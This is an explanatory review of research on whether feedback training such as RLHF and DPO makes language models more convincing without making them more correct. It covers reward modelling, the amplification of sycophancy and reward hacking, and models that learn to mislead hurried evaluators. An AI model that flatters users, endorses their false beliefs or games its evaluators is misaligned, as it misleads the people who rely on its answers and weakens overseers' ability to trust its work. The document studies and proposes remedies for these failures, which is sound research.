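# Evidence that feedback training makes language models more convincing without making them more correct

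## How models are trained on human feedback, and what the claim says

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to continue text. Later stages of training turn them into assistants. Some of these stages use people's ratings of a model's answers to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Feedback training is any training of this kind, whether the ratings come from people or from a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

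Human raters sometimes approve a wrong answer because it looks right, which rewards the model as much as approving a correct one would. If this happens often enough, training could produce a model that wins approval more often than before but is not correct more often. Researchers disagree about whether this happens outside the laboratory, how large the effect is, and whether feedback training causes it. Some of that disagreement arises because researchers use the same term for different things they measure.

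### From base model to assistant

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it hasn't been trained to be useful, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. To address this, they applied a three-step method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still presents those steps as the standard pipeline.

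Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts. Developers now often use responses from other models instead. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of their model's training in *Olmo 3*. They took much of the SFT data for the model's reasoning version from two existing models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

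Next comes the preference stage, which uses comparisons between responses. Saying which of two answers is better is usually easier than writing an ideal one. In RLHF, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r, and its training adjusts these numbers to fit a rule called the Bradley–Terry model:

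P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The score r is the number that best accounts for the raters' choices, and the rule has no term for whether a response is true.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the SFT model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. People play no direct part in this step, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

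A popular alternative dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective, which is reward minus the penalty for drifting. They showed that for the model that best meets this objective, the reward of a response equals

β × log(its probability under the trained model ÷ its probability under the starting model)

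plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley–Terry rule uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels, and the comparisons can train the language model directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) thus raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without any reinforcement learning. It aims at the same target as RLHF, so a bias in the comparisons can reach the model either way.

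Many recent models also train on verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes without relying on anyone's approval. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a program to compare answers to maths problems with reference answers, run test cases on code, and check whether responses obeyed explicit constraints in the prompt. Open-ended conversation has no such check, so they had another language model score the quality of each response. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model for the same purpose.

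Real pipelines don't always follow this sequence. Apertus 1.5, one of the models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026), goes through reinforcement learning before DPO. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning altogether. The comparisons also don't have to come from people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues paired a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model and labelled the strong model's response as preferred. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Knowing that a model went through a preference stage is therefore little help in judging how much human approval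 shaped it.

### Correctness, approval and training reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that people often conflate. Correctness is whether an output is right by a reliable standard, such as a full test suite or careful expert checking with no time limit. Approval is whether a human evaluator, usually working alone and in a hurry, judges the output right or good. Training reward is the number the algorithm tries to increase, typically a reward model's score.

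Developers want correct responses, but they optimise a training reward instead because having experts check responses is too expensive at the scale of training. They collect quick human judgements in place of expert checks. Even these are too slow to collect for every response the model tries out in training, so developers use a reward model to predict them.

Each substitution introduces errors. Hurried evaluators rely on shortcuts, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. A reward model learns evaluators' mistakes along with their sound judgements, and adds errors of its own. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements were not in the training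 data. Correctness was also only one of the project's criteria. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, and told their contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that do not serve the goal the reward is meant to measure. In older examples, the problem was obvious to anyone who looked at the output. A program playing a boat game steered in circles, hitting the same target repeatedly because hits earned points. A summarising model raised its score on an automatic measure called ROUGE with summaries that were barely readable. Training on human feedback could produce hacks that people miss when they check the output, because they can be fooled by the same things that fooled the people who gave the feedback.

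### Two ways for approval to rise

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before feedback training and gets 60 right. An evaluator accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so the approval rate is 70%. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, is 16 out of 40, or 40%. After training, the approval rate rises to 80%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

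| | Before training | (a) More convincing | (b) More correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 54 | 72 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 26 | 8 |
| Approval | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 23% | 33% | 10% |

The claim describes only (a). A developer who tracks only approval cannot tell (a) from (b), but someone who acts on the accepted answers is much worse off under (a), where a third of those answers are wrong, compared with a tenth under (b).

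Rising approval with flat correctness does not establish (a) unless the false positive rate also rises. Training might make right answers clearer, so that the evaluator recognises more of them. If the evaluator accepted all 60 right answers and the same 16 wrong ones, approval would reach 76% even though the evaluator was misled no more often than before.

The false positive rate can also mislead. Suppose training corrects 20 of the original 40 wrong answers, and the evaluator had already rejected all 20. Of the 20 wrong answers that remain, the evaluator accepts 16, so the false positive rate has doubled from 40% to 80% even though none of those answers has changed. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

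### Whose approval

Annotator feedback comes from people hired to rate responses, and user feedback comes from people using the product. Annotator feedback is still used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers, engaged through outside platforms, who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". User feedback includes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which OpenAI added as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

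A result about annotators may not apply to users, or the reverse. Annotators work from instructions and can be told to check facts, but they have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Users know what they wanted, but they often ask because they don't know the answer, and they may have stated an opinion in the question. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

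That agreeableness is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user where the facts or sound judgement call for something else. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower, measurable definition based on how often a model endorses a false belief that the prompt states or implies. Other researchers include excessive praise, uncritical moral support and a reluctance to push back, even where no factual error is involved.

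Sycophancy overlaps with the pattern in column (a) but is not the same. For example, a faulty program that passes a reviewer's quick tests is convincing and wrong without flattering anyone. Excessive praise for a weak poem is sycophantic, but it can't be marked as an error using an answer key. Evidence about sycophancy is therefore at best indirect evidence about the pattern in column (a), and vice versa.

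### Four claims under one heading

The modest claim is that feedback training *can* make a model more convincing without making it more correct. One sound demonstration would establish this, and Wen and colleagues offer one in which evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer.

It is a stronger claim that feedback training does this in ordinary practice. Whether it does depends on how careful developers' raters are, how often developers refresh the reward model, and how much weight they give to verifiable rewards alongside people's preferences. An experiment that optimises one small model against one reward cannot settle the question. Even if a commercial model passes every test of correctness, we learn little from that about how training on approval alone would have affected it.

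Testing the claim that feedback training causes sycophancy requires measuring sycophancy before and after the preference stage, and even then results can differ. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubles after DPO. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three other tests on a model of the same family and size and found that DPO raised each score, already above 60%, by two to four percentage points. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap.

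The DPO data for this model came from pairings of stronger with weaker models, comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, and a small set of synthetic conversations. Human raters did not choose between the responses, so a large rise at this stage would not show that people's approval directly caused it. A habit that first appears during SFT may still have started in an earlier model's feedback training, because much SFT data comes from models that have already been through a preference stage, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

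Finally, some people expect the effect to grow with capability. A more capable model can produce errors that are harder to spot, which would raise the false positive rate, but it should also make fewer errors, leaving evaluators fewer wrong answers to accept. Finding out which tendency is stronger requires comparing models of different ability under similar training, with the evaluators' skill and time held fixed.

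Researchers hold roughly three views. The first is that training on approval teaches models to win approval. Shapira and colleagues give a formal account of this, in which the reward inherits raters' bias where they favour agreement over accuracy, and optimisation amplifies it. Others hold that feedback training makes models more accurate because raters on the whole prefer right answers, and they can cite the gains in truthfulness that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT. Yang and colleagues argue that sycophancy, at least, comes mainly from earlier training and is largely in place before the preference stage begins.

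## The case that training on approval teaches models to persuade

On this view, the reward reflects raters' preference for pleasing falsehoods, and optimisation amplifies that preference. But raters also prefer many true answers, and this loose version of the argument doesn't show which preference has the stronger effect. Shapira and colleagues (ICML 2026) resolve this by deriving the conditions under which optimisation makes a model more or less sycophantic, and they trace both conditions to the raters' choices.

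### What optimisation does to a model's answers

For a prompt x, Shapira and colleagues write the RLHF objective, reward minus the penalty for drifting, as a search for the model π that maximises

(average reward of π's responses to x) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π_base is the starting model and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities for the possible responses have moved away from it. A larger β weakens the penalty, so β stands for how hard training pushes towards reward. (It is the reciprocal of the β in the DPO formula above.) The model that best meets this objective gives each response y the probability

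π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z

where r is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture training invents nothing. It takes the responses the starting model might have given anyway and multiplies the probability of each by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

Theorem 1 of the paper follows from this. Let g be any behaviour that one can score in a response, for instance 1 if the response endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

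(average g after training) − (average g before) = Cov(g, e^(β × r)) ÷ Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's own responses. A behaviour grows exactly when the responses that show it tend to carry more weight than the responses that don't. It makes no difference whether the raters wanted the behaviour or even noticed it.

One of the prompts in the paper asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that the user thinks the answer is yes, which is false. Suppose a model has only two responses, agreeing with the user or correcting them, and initially agrees 30% of the time. If β is 2 and the agreeing response scores 0.5 more than the correction, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by e^1, or about 2.72. They rise from 30 to 70 to about 82 to 70, so the model now endorses the false belief 54% of the time. If the correction scores 0.5 more instead, the odds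 fall to about 11 to 70 and the rate falls to 14%.

A gap of 0.5 is not large. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, it means raters pick the agreeing response 62% of the time. The table gives the rate after training for this gap at several strengths of optimisation.

| Endorses the false belief before training | Response with the higher reward | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Agreeing | 54% | 76% | 98% |
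| 30% | Correcting | 14% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | Agreeing | 3% | 7% | 60% |

The bottom row concerns a model that is nearly sure of its answer. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance contains the factor p × (1 − p), where p is the starting rate. That factor is 0.21 for a model that starts at 30% and about 0.01 for one that starts at 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly disappears when the starting model is confident in what it knows, independently of what the user believes. This holds for moderate optimisation, but very strong optimisation can still amplify a response that was initially rare, as the last cell shows.

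The condition about the user matters more, because a model may answer a neutral question with certainty but become less certain once the person states an opinion, and p is the rate after the opinion is in the prompt. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, gave way to pushback on 52.3% of a set of medical diagnosis questions, and on 48.9% of those where it had shown complete certainty. Across eleven frontier models, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that pushback had several times more effect when a model was close to undecided, but in the most affected models about half of the total effect still came from questions they had answered with certainty. Both papers tested finished models, so their results don't show what those models were like before preference training. But the results make it hard to assume that a model that can answer a question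 correctly will keep its answer under pushback, and a small reward gap changes behaviour most when the starting rate is near 50%.

### From agreeable errors to convincing ones

Agreeing with the user is only one way to win approval. Theorem 1 holds for any behaviour, so it also applies to giving wrong answers that look right.

The evaluator from the earlier example accepts 54 of 60 right answers and 16 of 40 wrong ones. Here, those 100 answers represent the range of answers a model might give to a single question. Accepted answers earn a reward of 1, rejected answers earn 0, and β is 1. After training, approval rises from 70% to 86%. Correctness also rises, from 60% to 69%, because the evaluator accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The false positive rate rises from 40% to 64% because training shifts the model's wrong answers toward those that convince the evaluator. Of the accepted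 answers, 23% are wrong, as before, so someone who acts on them is neither better nor worse off.

So the same reward can make a model more accurate and its remaining errors harder to catch, and the theorem alone doesn't support this view over its rival. The case for persuasion is strongest when the model has no right answer to give. If all its possible answers are wrong and the evaluator accepts 40% of them, the same training raises approval to 64% while correctness stays at zero. The reward can then favour answers only for how they look. This applies to questions beyond the model's ability, unless raters score an admission of ignorance above a convincing guess. We can't determine from the theorem how much of a model's work consists of such questions.

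### How raters' bias becomes reward bias

Optimisation amplifies differences in reward but doesn't create them. If a test suite or proof checker rewarded false agreement more than a correction, it would be faulty. A learned reward could do the same while accurately recording what raters preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the first response's score minus the second's equals log(P ÷ (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the first response.

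To find out whether agreement as such earns more, one has to look at mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparing two agreeing responses, or two corrections, reveals nothing about how the groups rank against each other. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic:

B = the average, over mixed pairs, of log(P ÷ (1 − P))

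with P now the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response. They prove that if raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry rule and the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons, B equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of corrections. Under weak optimisation, the sign of that gap decides whether sycophancy rises or falls.

B can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement, because the logarithm gives lopsided comparisons far more influence than close ones. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something plainly foolish and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But each mild response contributes +0.41 to the average and each foolish one −4.60, so B is about −0.09, and agreement gets less reward on average than correction.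 Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority for agreement is.

The average reward gap determines whether sycophancy rises or falls only when optimisation is weak. As β grows, the best-scoring responses dominate, and a model can drop the foolish endorsements and keep the mild ones. With the scores in this example and β at 1, a model that initially agrees 30% of the time ends up agreeing 37% of the time, despite the negative average. Strong optimisation can also reduce sycophancy where the average reward favours agreement, if a few corrections score extremely well.

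Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry rule either. In the paper's four-response counterexample, B is positive, at 0.32, yet the fitted reward slightly favours correction. For preferences that don't fit the rule, the paper proves a weaker result, that the reward favours agreement if B is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. If every preference probability lies between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, a B of 0.22 is enough. Raters would produce that B by choosing the agreeing response about 56% of the time in every mixed pair.

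The bias favors whatever the user already thinks, regardless of its politics or accuracy. B can be positive both for a prompt that takes one side of an issue and for a prompt that takes the opposite side, so collecting prompts from both sides doesn't remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found this preference in rating data, and offer two explanations for it. A rater may find the agreeing response kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's misconception and mark the correction as wrong. If shared misconceptions account for much of the bias, it should be worst when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer, because that person holds whatever misconception the prompt contains. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data, which includes thumbs-up ratings from users, yields more sycophantic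 models than ratings from independent annotators, but they do not test this.

### How often reward models favour agreement

The theory does not specify how many prompts have a reward that favours agreement. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from standard benchmarks and added pressure from a user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user. They scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, which had roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

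On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses received higher rewards on average. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user made a suggestion, and it was similar for all three reward models.

The reward favoured correction on the other 60–70% of prompts, where the same optimisation pressure *reduces* sycophancy. The measured share therefore doesn't show that training makes a model more sycophantic overall. Suppose the sycophancy rate starts at 30% on every prompt, β is 2, and the reward gap is 0.5 towards agreement on 35% of prompts and 0.5 towards correction on the rest. The rate rises to 54% on the first group and falls to 14% on the second, so the overall rate falls from 30% to 28%. Whether the overall rate rises or falls depends on the share of prompts where the reward favours agreement, the size of the reward gaps, and how close the starting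 rate on each prompt is to 50%.

Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-N selection to check whether the gap predicts behaviour. This method draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it favours high-reward responses without any training. They prove a counterpart of Theorem 1 showing that selection multiplies a response's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher. With N at 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median practically disappears. This formula describes best-of-N selection exactly, whereas real training only approximates the exponential formula.

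Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the direction of the measured gap and applied best-of-N to a separate model that had been through SFT only. As N increased, the share of selected answers that were sycophantic rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. Some match was to be expected, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on specially produced responses carries over to another model's ordinary responses. In a further comparison, a version of the SFT model that had gone on to reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the SFT model over the full set of prompts. That comparison covers only one pair of models, and other stage-by-stage measurements suggest smaller changes.

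The weakest part of the measurement is how Shapira and colleagues obtained the responses. Through system prompts, they got agreement by telling the model to support the user's stance and not acknowledge that the stance could be wrong, and they got corrections by telling it to put factual accuracy first. Responses written under such different instructions are likely to differ in warmth and assertiveness as well as content, and the researchers say they did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. Not every prompt contains a clear false belief, either. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

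The reward models were also small and fairly old by 2026. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) partly addressed both worries in *One Bias After Another*. They tested four newer reward models that rank near the top of a public leaderboard, and an older DeBERTa model, on right and wrong answers to benchmark questions. They kept only the questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user had expressed no view, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The newer models then preferred the wrong answer on 24% to 58% of these questions, and the older one on 63%.

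These figures measure different things from the 30–40% above and shouldn't be compared with it. They do show that better reward models still have the bias, and that it varies considerably between models. Two of the newer models had the same training recipe and differed mainly in size. The one with 0.6 billion parameters sided with the mistaken user on 43% of questions, and the one with 8 billion did so on 24%. A larger reward model can therefore help, although size made little difference among the three that Shapira and colleagues tried.

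### Penalising agreement

If the trouble lies in the reward, one remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. Among all models that satisfy this condition, they chose the one closest to the ordinary RLHF solution, and proved that one can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. For a single prompt,

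λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(m₁ ÷ m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(β × r) over the starting model's agreeing responses and m₀ the average over its corrections. In the two-response example λ is 0.5, which cancels the gap and leaves the rate at 30%. Where the reward already favours the correction, λ is zero and the fall to 14% goes ahead. The penalty prevents growth and does nothing about the sycophancy that was there before. Because computing λ separately for every prompt would be impractical, the authors also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, which holds the line only on average.

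Penalising agreement during training requires a reliable way to detect it. Users often imply a stance without stating it, a response can endorse that stance softly, and training will tend to favour whatever forms of agreement the detector misses. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, or the model will be penalised for agreeing with users who are right. Fein and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried to remove the agreement bias from reward models by deleting a single direction in the models' internal activations. They could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without losing useful agreement or causing some other problem.

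Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, and they leave it to future work whether the minimal correction keeps more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one would. Limited tests of similar penalties are encouraging. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward and used best-of-N selection on feedback about 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As N grew, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the plain reward and less under the penalised reward.

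Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, scored candidate responses on many separate criteria, including sycophancy, and fine-tuned three open models on the best candidate for each prompt. Penalizing sycophancy more heavily in this selection shrank the difference between the ratings a model gave the same text when the user liked it and when the user disliked it. The effect extended to a type of text left out of the training, though some difference remained. Reinforcement learning is a harder test than this fine-tuning on a fixed pool of responses, because the model keeps producing new responses and can discover ways round a penalty.

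The same experiment complicates Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that their theory supports replacing human ratings with written rules or judgements by other models, which would not inherit annotators' biases. Gaebler and colleagues used judgements by models, guided by Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The reward they fitted to the judgements of Google's Gemma 3 still favoured sycophantic responses. The weight on sycophancy was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so the bias is not inevitable, but replacing human raters doesn't guarantee its removal.

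Penalizing one flaw can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on long responses. The average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. At the highest penalty, though, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left both at their starting levels. Nobody has shown that a penalty on agreement would have this effect, but a developer who measured only agreement would miss it if it did.

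## The case that feedback training makes models more accurate

People approve true answers more often than convincing falsehoods. If raters can usually tell the two apart, optimising for their approval should make true answers more common. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favoured correcting the user on most prompts, and in the worked example above, training on a fallible evaluator's approval still made the model more accurate.

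On this view, feedback training improves accuracy by making a model more likely to use the facts it already has, while teaching it few new ones. A base model was trained on both facts and myths, and it continues a text with whichever it predicts is more likely to come next. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI described the training, which used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

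### InstructGPT and common misconceptions

The early evidence comes largely from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, such as the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Larger base models did worse, apparently because they were better at imitating people, including their mistakes.

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on these questions after each stage of training. The table gives the share of answers that were both true and informative for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. ("I have no comment" counts as true but not informative.) The released InstructGPT differs from the "feedback only" model only in that it also kept training on ordinary text during reinforcement learning, to limit drops in its scores on other benchmarks.

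| Prompt | Base model | SFT | Feedback only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six example questions and answers | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Instruction to answer only when certain | 23% | 26% | 38% | 49% |
| Both | 24% | 21% | 59% | 32% |

InstructGPT went through SFT before the preference stage, so its lead over the SFT model is the best available estimate of what feedback added. SFT alone barely changed these scores, but with the first prompt, the preference stage then raised the score from 27% to 69%. The gain grew with model size. The score rose only from 26.7% to 28.5% at 1.3 billion parameters, but from 25.3% to 46.4% at 6 billion. One would expect this pattern if feedback draws out knowledge that larger models have more of.

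The size of these gains is doubtful, however, because a program trained to imitate human judges scored the answers. When people judged them, Ouyang and colleagues found "small but significant" improvements over GPT-3, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3. The benchmark's creators, Evans, Lin and Hilton, looked into the discrepancy in a 2022 comparison of newer models. InstructGPT often hedged, and hedged answers had usually been true in the data used to train the scoring program, so the program scored InstructGPT too highly. Some of the hedges were bogus, with InstructGPT saying that a matter was hard to settle because it depended on several factors that had nothing to do with the difficulty.

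Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this habit of hedging came from the feedback. They had told their contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model seems to have learned to reward answers that only sounded humble. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. So part of the best-known evidence for greater accuracy may be a small case of answers becoming more convincing but not more correct, because a style that pleased the raters also led the scoring program to overrate the answers.

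### Invented content

A second result from the same project depends on which models are compared. Contractors checked how often a model made up information in tasks where everything it needed was in the prompt, such as summarising a text. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT did this 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The results table that OpenAI published with its announcement has slightly different figures and includes the SFT model.

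| | Base model | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for the whole reduction in invented content, and the preference stage undid some of it. Yet contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to the SFT model's about 73% of the time. Approval rose while one kind of accuracy fell, although the preference figure covers all kinds of prompts and the invention figures cover only some. The SFT model may also have invented less because it wrote less. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues wondered whether the SFT model's good score came from very short or broken responses.

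Scores on other benchmarks moved in both directions. On SQuADv2, a reading test, the largest SFT model scored 65.9 when the prompt included worked examples. Feedback alone lowered the score to 52.0, while InstructGPT, which was also trained on ordinary text, scored 69.9. The score measures how closely an answer matches the wording of a reference answer, so a chattier style could lower it without any loss of understanding. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage and style matters less, accuracy rose from 74% after SFT to 76% with feedback alone and 82% for InstructGPT. Most of the HellaSwag gain came with the training on ordinary text, which doesn't depend on human approval.

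### A fall in truthfulness

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) repeated the stage-by-stage comparison on four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, using about 100,000 human comparisons from a dataset that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2022. They trained each model with SFT on the responses people preferred, then separately with RLHF and with DPO. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods, and most of the drop came from SFT.

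The 25% fall in truthfulness is almost certainly relative, because the 31% improvement in moral judgement that Li and colleagues report in the sentence before it is relative. The average error rate on the moral judgement test fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after RLHF and to 40.3% after DPO. That is a fall of about 17 percentage points, or 31% of the starting rate. If the truthfulness figure was calculated the same way, a model that began with 32% of the questions right would end with 24%.

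Random guessing among four or five options gets 20–25% right, so a model at that level has little accuracy left to lose. The test also depends on following instructions, because the model has to repeat the correct option. In a sample from Li and colleagues, the question is whether more people are alive today or have died in the past. The model gives the number of the correct option and then writes out the opposite claim.

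Even with strong models, a multiple-choice test shows only whether a model can pick the true statement from a list, not what it would have written without the options, whether it would have declined to answer, or whether its answer would have convinced anyone. The same model can also look quite different in the two formats. InstructGPT did much better than GPT-3 on written answers, but Evans and colleagues estimated that, at its observed rate of improvement, a version with a billion times GPT-3's parameters would score only 48% on multiple choice, compared with about 95% for humans. TruthfulQA also contains only questions chosen because people get them wrong, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions.

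Two other results from Li and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the models answered more than what they knew. On the moral test, the models had to say whether each of 983 actions was wrong. All of them were, so "yes" was always correct. On a test of stereotypes, the models had to say whether they agreed with prejudiced statements, so "yes" was always a bad answer. After training, the models did much better on the first test and much worse on the second. A greater readiness to say yes would produce both results. Li and colleagues attribute the second to sycophancy.

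The fall in truthfulness is therefore weak evidence that human preferences make models less accurate, and better evidence that SFT can. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the usual training of assistants often leads to more false statements, and they attributed part of the increase to SFT on facts the model had not seen before. A model trained to imitate responses whose facts it doesn't know learns to state things without knowing them. Lin, Gao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on more factual responses doesn't necessarily make a model more factual.

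### Giving raters something to check

A rater who doesn't know the correct answer can judge little about a model's answer except how it reads. Two early systems tried to change this by making the model show its sources. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and collect passages to support its answer, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with quotations. Raters could compare the answer with the quoted text, which takes less knowledge than judging the answer without sources.

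Evans and colleagues found that larger WebGPT models gave a higher share of true and informative answers, whereas larger GPT-3 models did not. But human feedback was only one of several differences between the two. WebGPT also had a search engine, learned from human demonstrations, and generated several answers per question, keeping the one its reward model scored highest. Larger versions generated more answers, so the largest used about 3,700 times as much computing power per question as the smallest, compared with about 230 times for GPT-3. The trend therefore reflects the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

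Quotations can also mislead. A source may be wrong, or a model can answer from memory and then attach a passage that looks relevant. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found models answering this way. A rater who glances at the quotation and sees the right keywords may be more confident in a wrong answer than one who saw no quotation.

### Training on checked facts

Developers can also take the rater out of the loop and let a program compare the answer with a reference. For a long answer, a single verdict of right or wrong is too crude, because most long answers contain some of each. Factuality tuning, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this in four steps:

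1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, for example several biographies of Alan Turing.
2. A program splits each answer into short claims, such as "Turing was born in 1911" and "Turing was American".
3. It checks each claim against a reference text and gives the answer a score, the share of its claims that hold up. (Both of these fail, since Turing was British and born in 1912.)
4. Answers with higher scores become the preferred ones in pairs, and DPO trains the model on those pairs as if a person had chosen them.

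The method still uses preference training but changes how the preferred response is chosen. However, if a biography with eight true claims out of ten is preferred to one with five, training makes the preferred biography's two false claims more likely along with its true ones.

In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) rewarded each claim separately to reduce hallucination. The model in training splits its own answer into claims, compares each with Wikipedia and labels it on a five-step scale from correct to wrong. The program rewards true claims and penalizes false or unverifiable ones at the point where each claim ends. The model also rates how informative each claim is, and informative sentences get an extra reward, because otherwise a model could score well by saying almost nothing.

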